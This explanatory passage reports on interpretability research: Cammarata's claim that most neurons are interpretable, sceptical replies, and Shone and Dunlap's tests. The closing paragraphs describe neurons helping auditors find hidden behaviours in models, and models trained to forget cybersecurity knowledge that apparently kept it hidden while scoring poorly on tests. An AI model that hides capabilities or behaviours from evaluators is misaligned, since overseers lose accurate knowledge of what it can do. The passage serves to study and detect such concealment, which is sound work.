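Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has argued that a real ability to look inside models might let companies block all jailbreaks systematically, instead of discovering them one at a time, and find out what dangerous knowledge a model has. It might also make models acceptable in settings where even a few mistakes would be very harmful. No collection of probes offers these benefits, because a marker can reveal only the problem it was designed for, or one that an investigator recognises.

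Fully explaining a neural network may also be less hopeless than it looked in 2025. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (2026), Cammarata argues that researchers took up feature catalogues because they mistakenly believed that single neurons respond to unrelated things. The best-known example was a neuron in an image classifier that responded to both cats and cars. According to *Media Monitor* (2026), which summarises a report in MIT Technology Review, Cammarata now thinks the neuron detects a V shape that both share.

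After Cammarata retrained that classifier with ordinary improvements to its design, 99 to 100% of the neurons in its last layer were easy to interpret, up from almost none. In the language model Qwen3-32B, he counted each neuron's positive and negative activity separately and estimates that about 90% of these halves have one main function. Many that seem to have several functions developed them by extending a single original one. For example, a neuron that detected "iy" came to detect "diy" and then "do it yourself".

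If this is right, the arbitrariness of feature catalogues comes partly from the autoencoders, not the networks, and researchers could study the network's own parts. That would also weaken the argument that such complex systems are hard to explain. But the percentages for the language model are preliminary, and they depend on how weak a response can be and still count, and on what counts as one job. They also mostly concern what neurons respond to, so someone who could label every neuron would still have to explain how the neurons work together.

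*Media Monitor* also reports two sceptical replies. Potts, who defended interpretability against earlier critics, considers the essay little more than a hunch. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center writes that researchers understand less than 0.01% of what happens inside the best models. Cammarata works for Goodfire, an interpretability company with a commercial interest in the idea. OpenAI has discussed buying Goodfire or working with it, and The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman’s Eye* reports that OpenAI's chief executive was particularly interested in Cammarata's work.

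The first practical tests of neurons gave mixed results. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, found that neurons were usually worse at detecting harmful text than classifiers trained on labelled examples, much as features had been in Google DeepMind's tests. But neurons worked about as well as trained methods for steering models, and they helped an auditor find hidden behaviours.

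Shone and Dunlap also examined models that other researchers had trained to forget dangerous knowledge about cybersecurity. The models did worse on questions about the subject, so the treatment would have seemed successful to a developer who looked only at test scores. With most of the methods they tested, however, the knowledge appeared to be hidden rather than removed, and examining the neurons helped to show how it was hidden.
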